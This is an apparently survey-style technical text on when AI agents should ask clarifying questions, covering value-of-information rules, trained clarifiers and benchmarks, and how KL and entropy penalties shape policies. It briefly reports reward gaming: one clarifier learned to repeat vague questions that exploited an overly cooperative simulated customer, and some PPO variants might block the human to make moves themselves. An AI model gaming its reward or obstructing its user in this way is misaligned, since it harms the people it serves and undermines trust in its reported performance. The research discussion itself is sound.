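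The loss ℓ is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that can't be carried out. Minimax regret, unlike the value of information, needs no probabilities. It is zero when the same plan is best whichever possibility is true. In a sweet-making task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so an agent gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, and the regret is 0.093.

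Tang and colleagues paired facts that matter with similar-sounding ones that don't, such as the return times of two different vehicles. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash with a simulated operator modelled on the human replies. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. Before submitting a plan, the other three learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. This slight preference for relevant facts disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the four models, yet its first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of all tasks. The models followed their own judgement, so the results show what agents do by default, not how well a value-of-information calculation would have worked.

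### Looking further than one question

REVOIR and the agent of Dong and colleagues both value a question as if the agent would act immediately after the answer. This undervalues questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose archiving a project has a reward of 10 if both the finance and legal teams have finished with it and −10 otherwise, while leaving it alone has a reward of 0. Each team has finished with probability 0.5, independently. If the agent learns only that finance has finished, archiving has an expected reward of 0, no better than leaving the project alone. Either question alone therefore has no value, so an agent that looks one step ahead never asks, even though knowing both answers is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

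The planning tasks include cases of this. In one, the regret for a 25-minute limit on passengers' journeys was 0 for an agent that knew only the original records and 0.141 for one that knew all the other missing facts. For an early return time for one vehicle, regret fell from 0.353 to 0.007 between the same two agents. Looking two questions ahead would catch some of these cases, but it would raise the number of answers REVOIR simulates per decision from 25 to more than 600.

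### Setting the cost of a question

The rule also needs a penalty for asking, in the same units as the reward, and the developers chose this penalty in all these systems. REVOIR's penalty on ADAPT was 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so a gain of one percentage point would justify 20 questions. REVOIR still stopped after about two, so it must have estimated that a third would add almost nothing, although an agent that was told all the preferences did considerably better.

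Dong and colleagues varied the cost and compared their agent with baselines tuned separately for each cost. The table shows average net reward on the guessing and diagnosis tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Best tuned baseline | Its reward | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
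| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best baseline changed with the penalty for asking a question. The value-of-information agent needed no retuning and beat the baselines at the three lower penalties, but at the highest it did worse than an agent that never asks. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the penalty, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks. The result therefore suggests that the value-of-information agent overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for guessing animals.

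They assign the same cost to every question, which they call a first approximation. For a real user, a tenth question is probably more annoying than the first, and a question during a meeting is worse than one at a quiet moment. Asking for medical or personal details takes the user's time and also intrudes on their privacy. Developers could include any of these factors in *c*(*q*) without changing the rule, but they would first have to measure them with real users.

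## Training agents to ask and to help before the goal is known

REVOIR works out whether to ask at each decision, which can take dozens of model calls. Developers can instead train the model's policy to ask at the right moments, but the usual way of training assistants works against this. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that the human comparisons used for training usually involve conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. Judges therefore rate a clarifying question before the user has answered it, when it has not yet helped.

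### Why single-turn ratings favour a guess

Suppose judges give 10 to a reply that does what the user wanted, 2 to a reply that does something else, and 4 to a question, because a question gets nothing done. An agent that is 75% sure the user wants the old reports deleted has an expected score of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 if it guesses, twice the score for asking. Now suppose the trainer scores the whole conversation at the end and subtracts 1 for the interruption. An agent that asks will then do the right thing and earn 9, so moving the score to the end of the conversation makes asking better than guessing.

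A later reward is not enough to teach an agent to ask questions if it hardly ever asks any during training. Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant, which samples several attempts at the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. If none of the attempts includes a question, training cannot reinforce asking, even when a question would have led to a higher reward. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model that could ask questions but was rewarded only for its final answer. The model asked questions on only 8.7% of ambiguous queries.

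Researchers have tried several other rewards. Li and colleagues' full system, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the one for the final answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards questions that reveal the user's goal. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of asking and not asking. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) built CLARITI, which asks about incomplete software bug reports. AssistanceZero plays a building game without language and learns its partner's goal by watching.

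| System | What it sees | What earns reward | When the reward arrives | Hidden information used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain clarifier | Conversation and tool results | A rise in the probability of the true goal | After each answer | The user's full goal |
| CIGAsk | Query, any source text, conversation | A correct final answer, useful replies from the user, and asking only when the query is ambiguous | After each reply and at the end | The correct answer and an ambiguity label |
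| CLEAT | Conversation and a list of possible questions | A better task result than without the question | At the end of the task | The user's goal, held fixed across repeated runs |
| CLARITI | The incomplete bug report | Questions that are new, specific, answerable and relevant | Once it has written the questions | The complete bug report |
| AssistanceZero | The building so far and both players' moves | Correct changes to the building | After each move | The finished design |

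### Rewarding information about the goal

Deng and colleagues' clarifier works alongside a separate agent, which they leave unchanged. They tested it on τ-Bench, where agents use tools to serve simulated retail and airline customers. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's output, then either asks one question or stays silent. Its reward for a question *Q* that receives answer *A* is

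$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \ln P(g_j \mid x, Q, A, g_{<j}) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \ln P(g_j \mid x, g_{<j})$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, and *g*₁ to *g*_L are the tokens (words or parts of words) in a written description of the customer's true goal. The first term is the average log-probability that the model assigns to those tokens after the exchange, and the second is the average before it. The reward for staying silent is zero, so a question that gives the model no new information cannot score higher than silence.

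In one example, a customer wants to exchange shoes and pay with a particular gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange lowered the average from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking for the payment method raised it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, so the typical probability of each token almost doubled.

This reward was easy to game at first. The benchmark's simulated customer was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of the goal when asked any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add. The clarifier learned to repeat such questions. Deng and colleagues therefore trained it with a stricter customer who answered vague questions with "No, that's all", but they kept the cooperative customer for testing.

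They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a clarifier on retail conversations and paired it with five agents. The paper's headline result is that success rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with one. However, its results for the five agents average only 27.0%, so the gain appears to be 3.4 points. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps in total. An untrained clarifier using the larger Qwen3-8B asked 2.6 questions and slightly reduced success, to 23.0%.

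All five agents improved, but the test had only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and the average gain in each domain was only two or three tasks. The trained clarifier raised the Qwen3-8B agent's success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. The rate reached only 18.0% when the customer gave every detail in the first message, so most of this agent's failures had causes other than missing information.

In the paper, training the same agent on only the first term of the reward cut its success rate to 12.8%. This is puzzling because the trainer compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where the second term is identical for all of them, so removing it should hardly matter. The drop may be due to noise or to how that version scored silence.

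A question can also earn this reward when it comes too late to help. In one conversation, a customer asked for a cabin upgrade costing "up to $600", which might have been the limit for the upgrade or for the whole trip. The clarifier asked which one the customer meant, but the agent had already made the upgrade without getting the confirmation that the airline's rules required.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

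CIGAsk answers factual questions, such as queries about a company's financial tables. Its information reward depends on the correct answer *y\** rather than a description of the user's goal:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \ln P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \ln P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \text{ without the user's reply})$$

Both terms include the history *h*ₜ, which contains the agent's question, but only the first includes the user's reply. The reward is counterfactual because it compares the model's prediction after the reply with what it would have predicted without one. In one query, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. If the reply "2019" raised the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.8, IG would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Li and colleagues multiply IG by 0.3 before adding it to the other rewards.

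*P*_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model, so the scoring stays the same as the agent changes. When the current model did the scoring instead, the agent asked about 23% of ambiguous queries, down from 87%, and its answers got much worse. Deng and colleagues score questions with the model they are training, but their reward still rose steadily, so this does not always cause trouble.

The information reward says nothing about an attempt in which the agent never asked. A second reward, a signed bonus at the end of the conversation, covers this:

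| | Agent asked | Agent answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus favours asking. If an agent thinks a query is ambiguous with probability *p*, its expected bonus is 0.3(2*p* − 1) for asking and −0.3*p* for answering, so on the bonus alone it should ask whenever *p* is above one third. The threshold would be one half if a direct answer to a clear query earned +0.3 instead of 0.

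The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 financial queries. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with ReAct | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
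| Final answer and information reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and signed bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The signed bonus contributed most to getting the model to ask questions, and the information reward made those questions more useful. Training by imitation alone failed completely, even though the examples included clarifying questions.

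Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so with an unnecessary-question rate of 26%, roughly three in five of the queries that CIGAsk asked about were clear. A version built on Gemma-2-9B was much more selective, asking about 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. SGP, the best comparable method on the same model, had a reported score of 0.726, though under a different test protocol.

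All these results come from single training runs. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, so either the method is sensitive to this setting or the runs vary a lot. Li and colleagues allow up to three questions per query but do not report the average number asked.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

As the shared-drive example showed, the question that reveals most about the user is not always the one that most improves the result. CLEAT therefore rewards the difference in task results:

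$$g_\pi(h, z) = Q^\pi(h, z) - V^\pi(h)$$

*Q* is the expected result if the agent asks for information *z* at point *h* in the conversation and then follows its current policy π. *V* is the expected result if it just follows π from *h*, which may include asking a question.

The value of information described earlier assumes that the agent makes the best use of an answer, whereas CLEAT measures how the agent actually uses it. In one travel task, the user said they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this hint into a malformed search, while the trained one found a matching itinerary. Asking the same question was worth more to the trained model, so the researchers keep re-estimating the values during training.

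At each selected point in a conversation, a frozen model or the task's own form supplies up to six pieces of missing information. The trainer then runs the rest of the task five times with the same hidden goal:

1. The agent carries on as usual in two runs.
2. It first asks a question favoured by a small network, the controller, in two more.
3. It first asks a different question in the last run, in case the controller is undervaluing it.

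If the runs without an added question score 0.4 and 0.6, and those with the favoured question score 0.7 and 0.9, the estimated gain is the difference between the two averages, 0.3. The controller learns to predict this gain. The agent learns from the same runs, each scored against the average result of continuing without an added question. The controller makes some questions appear more often than the agent would have chosen them, so the trainer reweights the runs to correct for this. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted gain if that gain is positive, and otherwise lets the agent continue.

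The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and tested it in ten settings. It had the highest average score in each. The table gives percentages for four of them. Travel involves planning a trip around unstated preferences, the airline and retail tasks come from a successor to τ-Bench, and IN3 tests whether the agent asks only when a request is incomplete.

| Training | Travel | Airline | Retail | IN3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
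| None | 26.7 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 65.7 |
| Deng and colleagues' information reward | 43.8 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.7 |
| GRPO on task results | 42.3 | 24.3 | 27.5 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 50.5 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 77.5 |
| CLEAT | 63.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 84.0 |

CLEAT's leads are large on Travel and IN3 but often small elsewhere. The best baseline scored 33.3 on the airline tasks and 30.0 on the retail tasks, and CLEAT's averages over three runs had standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.3. Imitation did far better here than in Li and colleagues' experiment, so example conversations can teach a model to ask in some settings.

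In another test, the researchers used information gain instead of predicted task gain to choose which questions to try during training. The score on the airline tasks fell from 35.0 to 23.3, below the 26.7 reached with no guidance. On Travel, information gain scored 61.0, better than no guidance (56.2) but still below the full method. The researchers suggest that informative questions on the airline tasks may have used up turns the agent needed for the work itself.

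CLEAT subtracts a penalty for asking only where the benchmark sets one. On other benchmarks, the controller may interrupt the user for a tiny predicted gain. The paper doesn't report the average number of questions, so it is hard to tell how much work the agent creates for users. On IN3, the agent asked questions about 85.6% of the incomplete requests.

### Questions that users can answer

CLARITI asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Rewarding it for the final result would require running that agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions tried in training, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked for properties of good questions that they could score immediately.

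They first removed different kinds of detail from real bug reports, which cut the coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 versions. They estimated how much each kind of detail mattered using Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among several factors. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure had the largest weight, 0.34, and links to outside material had the smallest, 0.065. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the exact order is uncertain.

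The reward is the average of four scores: the share of questions whose answers are not already in the report, the share that are not generic or repetitive, the share that the user can answer, and the average weight of the details they ask for. Another language model assigns the scores. A set of questions that fails an early test does not reach the later ones, which prevents some easy ways of gaming the reward. For example, if a report says that a build failed with exit code 1, asking for the exit code would score perfectly on answerability, but it fails the first test. Stock questions about software versions would also score well on almost any report, so the second score penalises questions that resemble those asked about other reports.

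The trained model, based on Qwen3-8B, was tested on 250 incomplete reports with a simulated user who had the full version.

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. About 26% of its questions concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

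The rewards based on the user and the task both improved success. Without the answerability score, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing, and without the relevance weights it fell to 32.0%. Even so, only 37% of the full system's questions were answerable, about the same share as GPT-5's, so users would still face roughly two unanswerable questions for each answerable one. A question counts as answerable only if the original report contains the answer, so the score would penalise a question that a real user could answer from memory.

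CLARITI was also worse than GPT-5 at spotting gaps that require a deep understanding of the code. Asking every question at the start makes this harder to fix, since many gaps in the HiL-Bench tests became apparent only after work had begun.

### Learning the goal by helping

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by working beside them. Laidlaw and colleagues study this as an assistance game in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block gives both players a reward of +1, and each incorrect one gives them −1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

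They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. Early in training, the assistant can barely predict the design. If one block in ten is right, the average reward for placing a block is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. The reward is also noisy, because it is shared and depends on the human's moves too, and because sensible guesses are sometimes wrong. PPO has to use this one signal to learn both to predict the design and to act on its predictions.

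AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal from choosing the assistant's actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. From the history of play, AssistanceZero's network produces four outputs: promising moves for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house, and the probability of each possible next move by the human. During training, it learns the last two by comparing its predictions with the real design and the human's actual moves.

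The search uses these predictions to look ahead. It tries an assistant move *a*ᴿ, draws a human move *a*ᴴ from the predicted probabilities, and estimates the reward by averaging over designs θ:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here *s* is the current state of the building and *h*′ is the history after both moves. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a stone block belongs in a certain place, putting one there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a probability of 0.4 the expected reward would be −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. The search repeats this calculation over many sequences of moves, and training then shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search favoured.

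The first tests used a simulated human that imitated real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search mainly helped to train the network. The better PPO variants earned reward only for the assistant's own moves. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since an assistant might block the human to make the moves itself.

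The quality of the simulated human also mattered. Models of the human that planned the house as efficiently as possible built much faster than people and predicted people's moves badly. Those that only imitated people built too slowly because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. With this simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper cut them only to 241.

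In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants particularly liked how it handled corrections. If it built the walls too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

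Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the same approach for language models but did not test it. Messages would replace moves, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. They also did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because single moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to compare.

### Hidden goals and new users

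All of these systems need the hidden information during training, though not afterwards, and ordinary conversation records rarely contain it. A company can log what its customers typed and clicked, but it seldom has a full statement of what each one wanted. CIGAsk also needs someone to label each query as ambiguous or clear. Li and colleagues suggest replacing these labels with a measure of how much the model's sampled answers disagree, but they have not tested this. CLEAT has to restart a conversation from the same point several times, which is impractical with a live person.

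Simulated users solve these problems, but the training then depends on how well they answer. Li and colleagues tried two smaller models in place of GPT-4o, their usual simulated user. The 7-billion-parameter model worked almost as well. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the trained agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries instead of 87%. This model answered in line with the user's intention in only one of eight conversations checked, so good questions often received no reward.

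The trained skill carries over to some new tasks. Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned from retail conversations and helped more on airline tasks than on retail ones, though the airline sample was small. CLARITI's test reports came from different software projects than its training data. CLEAT also had the best scores on two games held out from its training, but they belonged to the same collection as two games it had trained on. But when CLEAT's researchers reran training with the information-gain reward, the trained model did worse on retail tasks than the untrained one.

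Li and colleagues' claim of transfer across datasets is weaker, because they retrained CIGAsk on each dataset and kept only the method and its settings the same. Without retraining, the model still rarely asked for clarification on two sets of ordinary trivia questions (5.6% and 9.4% of them), and its answers were as accurate as before.

Only AssistanceZero was tested with real people, who played the game it had trained on. Three of the four question-asking systems learned from simulated users, and the fourth, CLARITI, learned from another model's scores, with no user replying during training. So none of the four could learn from real users when a person would rather correct a mistake than answer another question.

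## What entropy and KL terms do to a policy

Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to produce a policy that gives the same response every time. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, when one response scores highest, the policy that maximizes expected reward gives that response a probability of 1. In practice, the text also becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

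A policy trained with either term may sometimes delete the old reports and sometimes archive them. How often it does each depends on the size of the rewards, the weights α and β, and the reference policy, none of which has to reflect the agent's posterior. The policy can therefore vary this way even if the agent is not unsure what the user wants.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write *r*(*y*) for the reward of response *y*. Training with a KL penalty maximises

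$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The best policy turns out to be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take the logarithm of the first formula and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Putting this into *J* cancels the reference policy and leaves

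$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

In the folder example, the reference policy archived with probability 0.8 and deleted with probability 0.2. Archiving had an expected reward of 6.25. Deleting had an expected reward of 7.5 if the system had a recycle bin and −17.5 if it didn't. The table shows how often the best policy deletes.

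| β | With a recycle bin | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75.3% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 46.6% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 24.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 22.1% | 2.3% |

As β grows, the policy's probability of deleting the reports approaches the reference policy's 20%. At β = 10, it permanently deletes them about once in 44 attempts, although deleting is far worse than archiving. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that π\* gives a nonzero probability to every action that has one under the reference policy, and presents this as protection against collapse. Keeping every action possible is useful when a chatbot chooses words, but less desirable when an agent can delete files.

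The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and *e*^(*r*/β) as the likelihood. This is the Bayesian inference in the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This inference produces a distribution over responses given one reward function, whereas the posterior in the earlier sections is a distribution over reward functions given what the user typed.

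How much the penalty helps depends on the reference policy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity and improves generalisation when the starting model is capable, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat. When the starting model is weak, the penalty can hold back learning.

### Entropy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference

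Suppose the reference policy gives each of *N* responses the same probability, 1/*N*. The KL divergence from it is then ln *N* − *H*(π), so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy, apart from a constant. An entropy bonus with weight α therefore has the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) describes the difference between a KL penalty and most maximum-entropy methods as a difference in priors. The KL penalty's prior is a pretrained language model, which gives low probability to most strings of words because they are nonsense, while the other methods use a uniform prior, which makes nonsense as probable as sensible text.

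Some developers use both terms. Collecting the logarithms in the combined objective gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The entropy bonus makes the policy less sensitive to reward, because the reward is now divided by α + β. It also flattens the reference policy by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. When α and β are equal, that power is one half, so a 4 to 1 preference for archiving in the reference policy counts as 2 to 1. With a recycle bin and both weights at 0.5, the agent deletes 63.6% of the time, compared with 46.6% under a KL penalty of 1 alone.

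### The reward that a policy encodes

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who knows β and has both the trained policy and the reference policy can recover the reward up to a constant:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

At β = 1 with a recycle bin, deletion rose from 20% to 46.6% and archiving fell from 80% to 53.4%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.846 for deletion and −0.404 for archiving. Their difference is 1.25, which equals the difference between the rewards of 7.5 and 6.25. The constant β ln *Z* is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is better. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this relation between probability ratios and rewards.

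A policy encodes just one reward function. The 46.6% would be the same whether the agent knew for certain that the rewards were 7.5 and 6.25 or had averaged them over two readings with very different rewards. The policy is identical in both cases, even though asking the user a question would be useless in the first and might be valuable in the second.

### Which altered rewards the policy can withstand

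There is a theorem that seems to connect entropy with uncertainty about the reward more directly. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved that training with an entropy bonus is the best way to prepare for the worst of a certain set of altered rewards. The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy π, the sum −Σ π(*y*) ln *q*(*y*) is smallest when the distribution *q* equals π, where the sum is the entropy of π. With α = 1, this gives

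$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] + H(\pi) = \min_q\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(y) - \ln q(y)\big]$$

The right side describes a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks *q* to minimise the average altered reward, *r* − ln *q*. The agent's best strategy is to maximise reward plus entropy.

In the paper's example, two actions are worth 2 and 1. The optimal policy chooses the first with probability 0.731, and the adversary then changes both rewards to 2.31. Because the rewards are now equal, the agent cannot gain by changing its policy.

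But both altered rewards are higher than the originals. Since −ln *q* is never negative, this adversary can only raise rewards, which is an odd thing to be robust against. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, resolved the problem by putting the uniform reference policy back into the formula. For a KL penalty with any reference policy,

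$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

Here Δ(*y*) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response *y*. Under the constraint, the adversary must raise some rewards in order to lower others. In the example with two actions, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, it lowers the first reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the second from 1 to 1.62. The policy is the same as before. The original reward now belongs to the set, and a larger β makes the set larger.

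For a given policy, the adversary's best choice is Δ(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)). This lowers the reward of any response that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy does, and the larger the increase, the larger the reduction. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that this altered reward changes whenever the policy does, so it is not a reward function in the usual sense. Δ also does not depend on how good the evidence about the reward is. The penalties in the next section lower a reward where the reward model is uncertain, whereas a KL penalty lowers it wherever the policy has made a response more likely, even if the reward model is right.

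β and the reference policy determine the set of altered rewards, so the set may leave out the reward function the agent should guard against. Suppose a developer trains the folder agent only on the more probable reading, under which deleting is worth 10 and archiving 5. With β = 1 and the same reference policy, the agent deletes 97.4% of the time, and the theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least 8.4 under every altered reward in the set. If the user wanted an archive and there is no recycle bin, deleting is worth −100 and archiving 10, and the policy's expected reward is −97.1.

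The theorem is still true, because that second reward function is outside the set for every value of β. The exponential function is convex, so the constraint can hold only if the average of Δ under the reference policy is zero or less. An altered reward must therefore give the reference policy an average reward at least as high as the original does. The reference policy earns 6 under the first reading and −12 under the second, so the second fails this condition.

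The agent can avoid this disaster by first averaging the reward over its posterior. With the averaged rewards and no recycle bin, it hardly ever deletes at β = 1. Averaging makes deletion rare by changing the reward, and the penalty does not contribute to this effect.

Eysenbach and Levine also describe a case in which the agent's probabilities determine the right amount of randomness. The agent keeps trying until it finds what the user wants, and it aims to use as few attempts as possible. The best fixed policy chooses each option in proportion to the square root of its probability. For two readings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it chooses them 55% and 45% of the time and needs 1.98 attempts on average. An entropy bonus with α = 1 produces this policy if the reward of each option is half the logarithm of its probability.

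So someone must already have put the posterior into the reward. The result also assumes that the agent learns nothing from failure. An agent that remembered its first attempt would try the more likely option and then the other, needing only 1.4 attempts on average.

### Early experiments with robots

Most of the evidence that entropy makes policies robust came from simulated control tasks. In the 2019 paper, the researchers used problems with five actions to check that maximum-entropy training converged to the policies the theory predicts. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, tested simulated robots. In one task, they trained robots to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle that was absent during training. The robot trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the robot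 trained with the bonus had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the researchers searched for the worst place to move the hole. The ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both handled small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy handled shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither handled larger ones. Adding random noise to an ordinary policy worked less well. In a navigation task, noise sometimes carried the agent around a new obstacle, but it also sent the agent into penalized areas. The maximum-entropy policy had learned to avoid these areas by acting less randomly on that part of the route.

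These experiments changed the environment but not the goal, so they are weak evidence about misunderstood instructions. The researchers also tested altered rewards on four standard control tasks, and only the maximum-entropy policies did well in the worst case. However, they drew the worst case from the set of rewards in their own theorem, and training maximises the worst-case result over that set. The test confirms that the method works as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show whether real mistakes about the reward resemble those in the set. The benefit also appeared only when α was fairly large.

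### Why entropy bonuses disappoint in language models

Another reason developers wanted an entropy bonus for language models is that a model's entropy often falls quickly during reinforcement learning, and its performance then stops improving. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) partly explains why. For a standard policy, the gradient is at most twice the entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy has almost no gradient to learn from.

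But when Shen added an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO on mathematics problems, the gains were minimal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*. The table gives average scores over five sets of mathematics problems. For "majority vote", they took the most common of 8 or 32 answers to each problem. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO, and SIREN is their own fix.

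| Training | Majority vote | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Dr.GRPO with an entropy bonus | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |

The weight of the bonus was also hard to set. Training was stable at 0.001, but at 0.005 entropy exploded by step 40, and the model sampled almost uniformly from its whole vocabulary and wrote nonsense.

A small calculation shows why the size of the vocabulary matters. Suppose that one token is worth 1 and *N* others are worth 0. The optimum with an entropy bonus gives the useless tokens a total probability of *N*/(*N* + *e*^(1/α)). In a game with ten useless moves, α = 0.1 wastes only 0.05% of the probability. With 150,000 useless tokens, about the size of a modern model's vocabulary, the same bonus wastes 87%. At α = 0.06 the waste is only 0.9%, so a modest change in α separates a working model from a broken one. (The values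 of α here are not comparable with the weights in the experiments, where the rewards have a different scale.)

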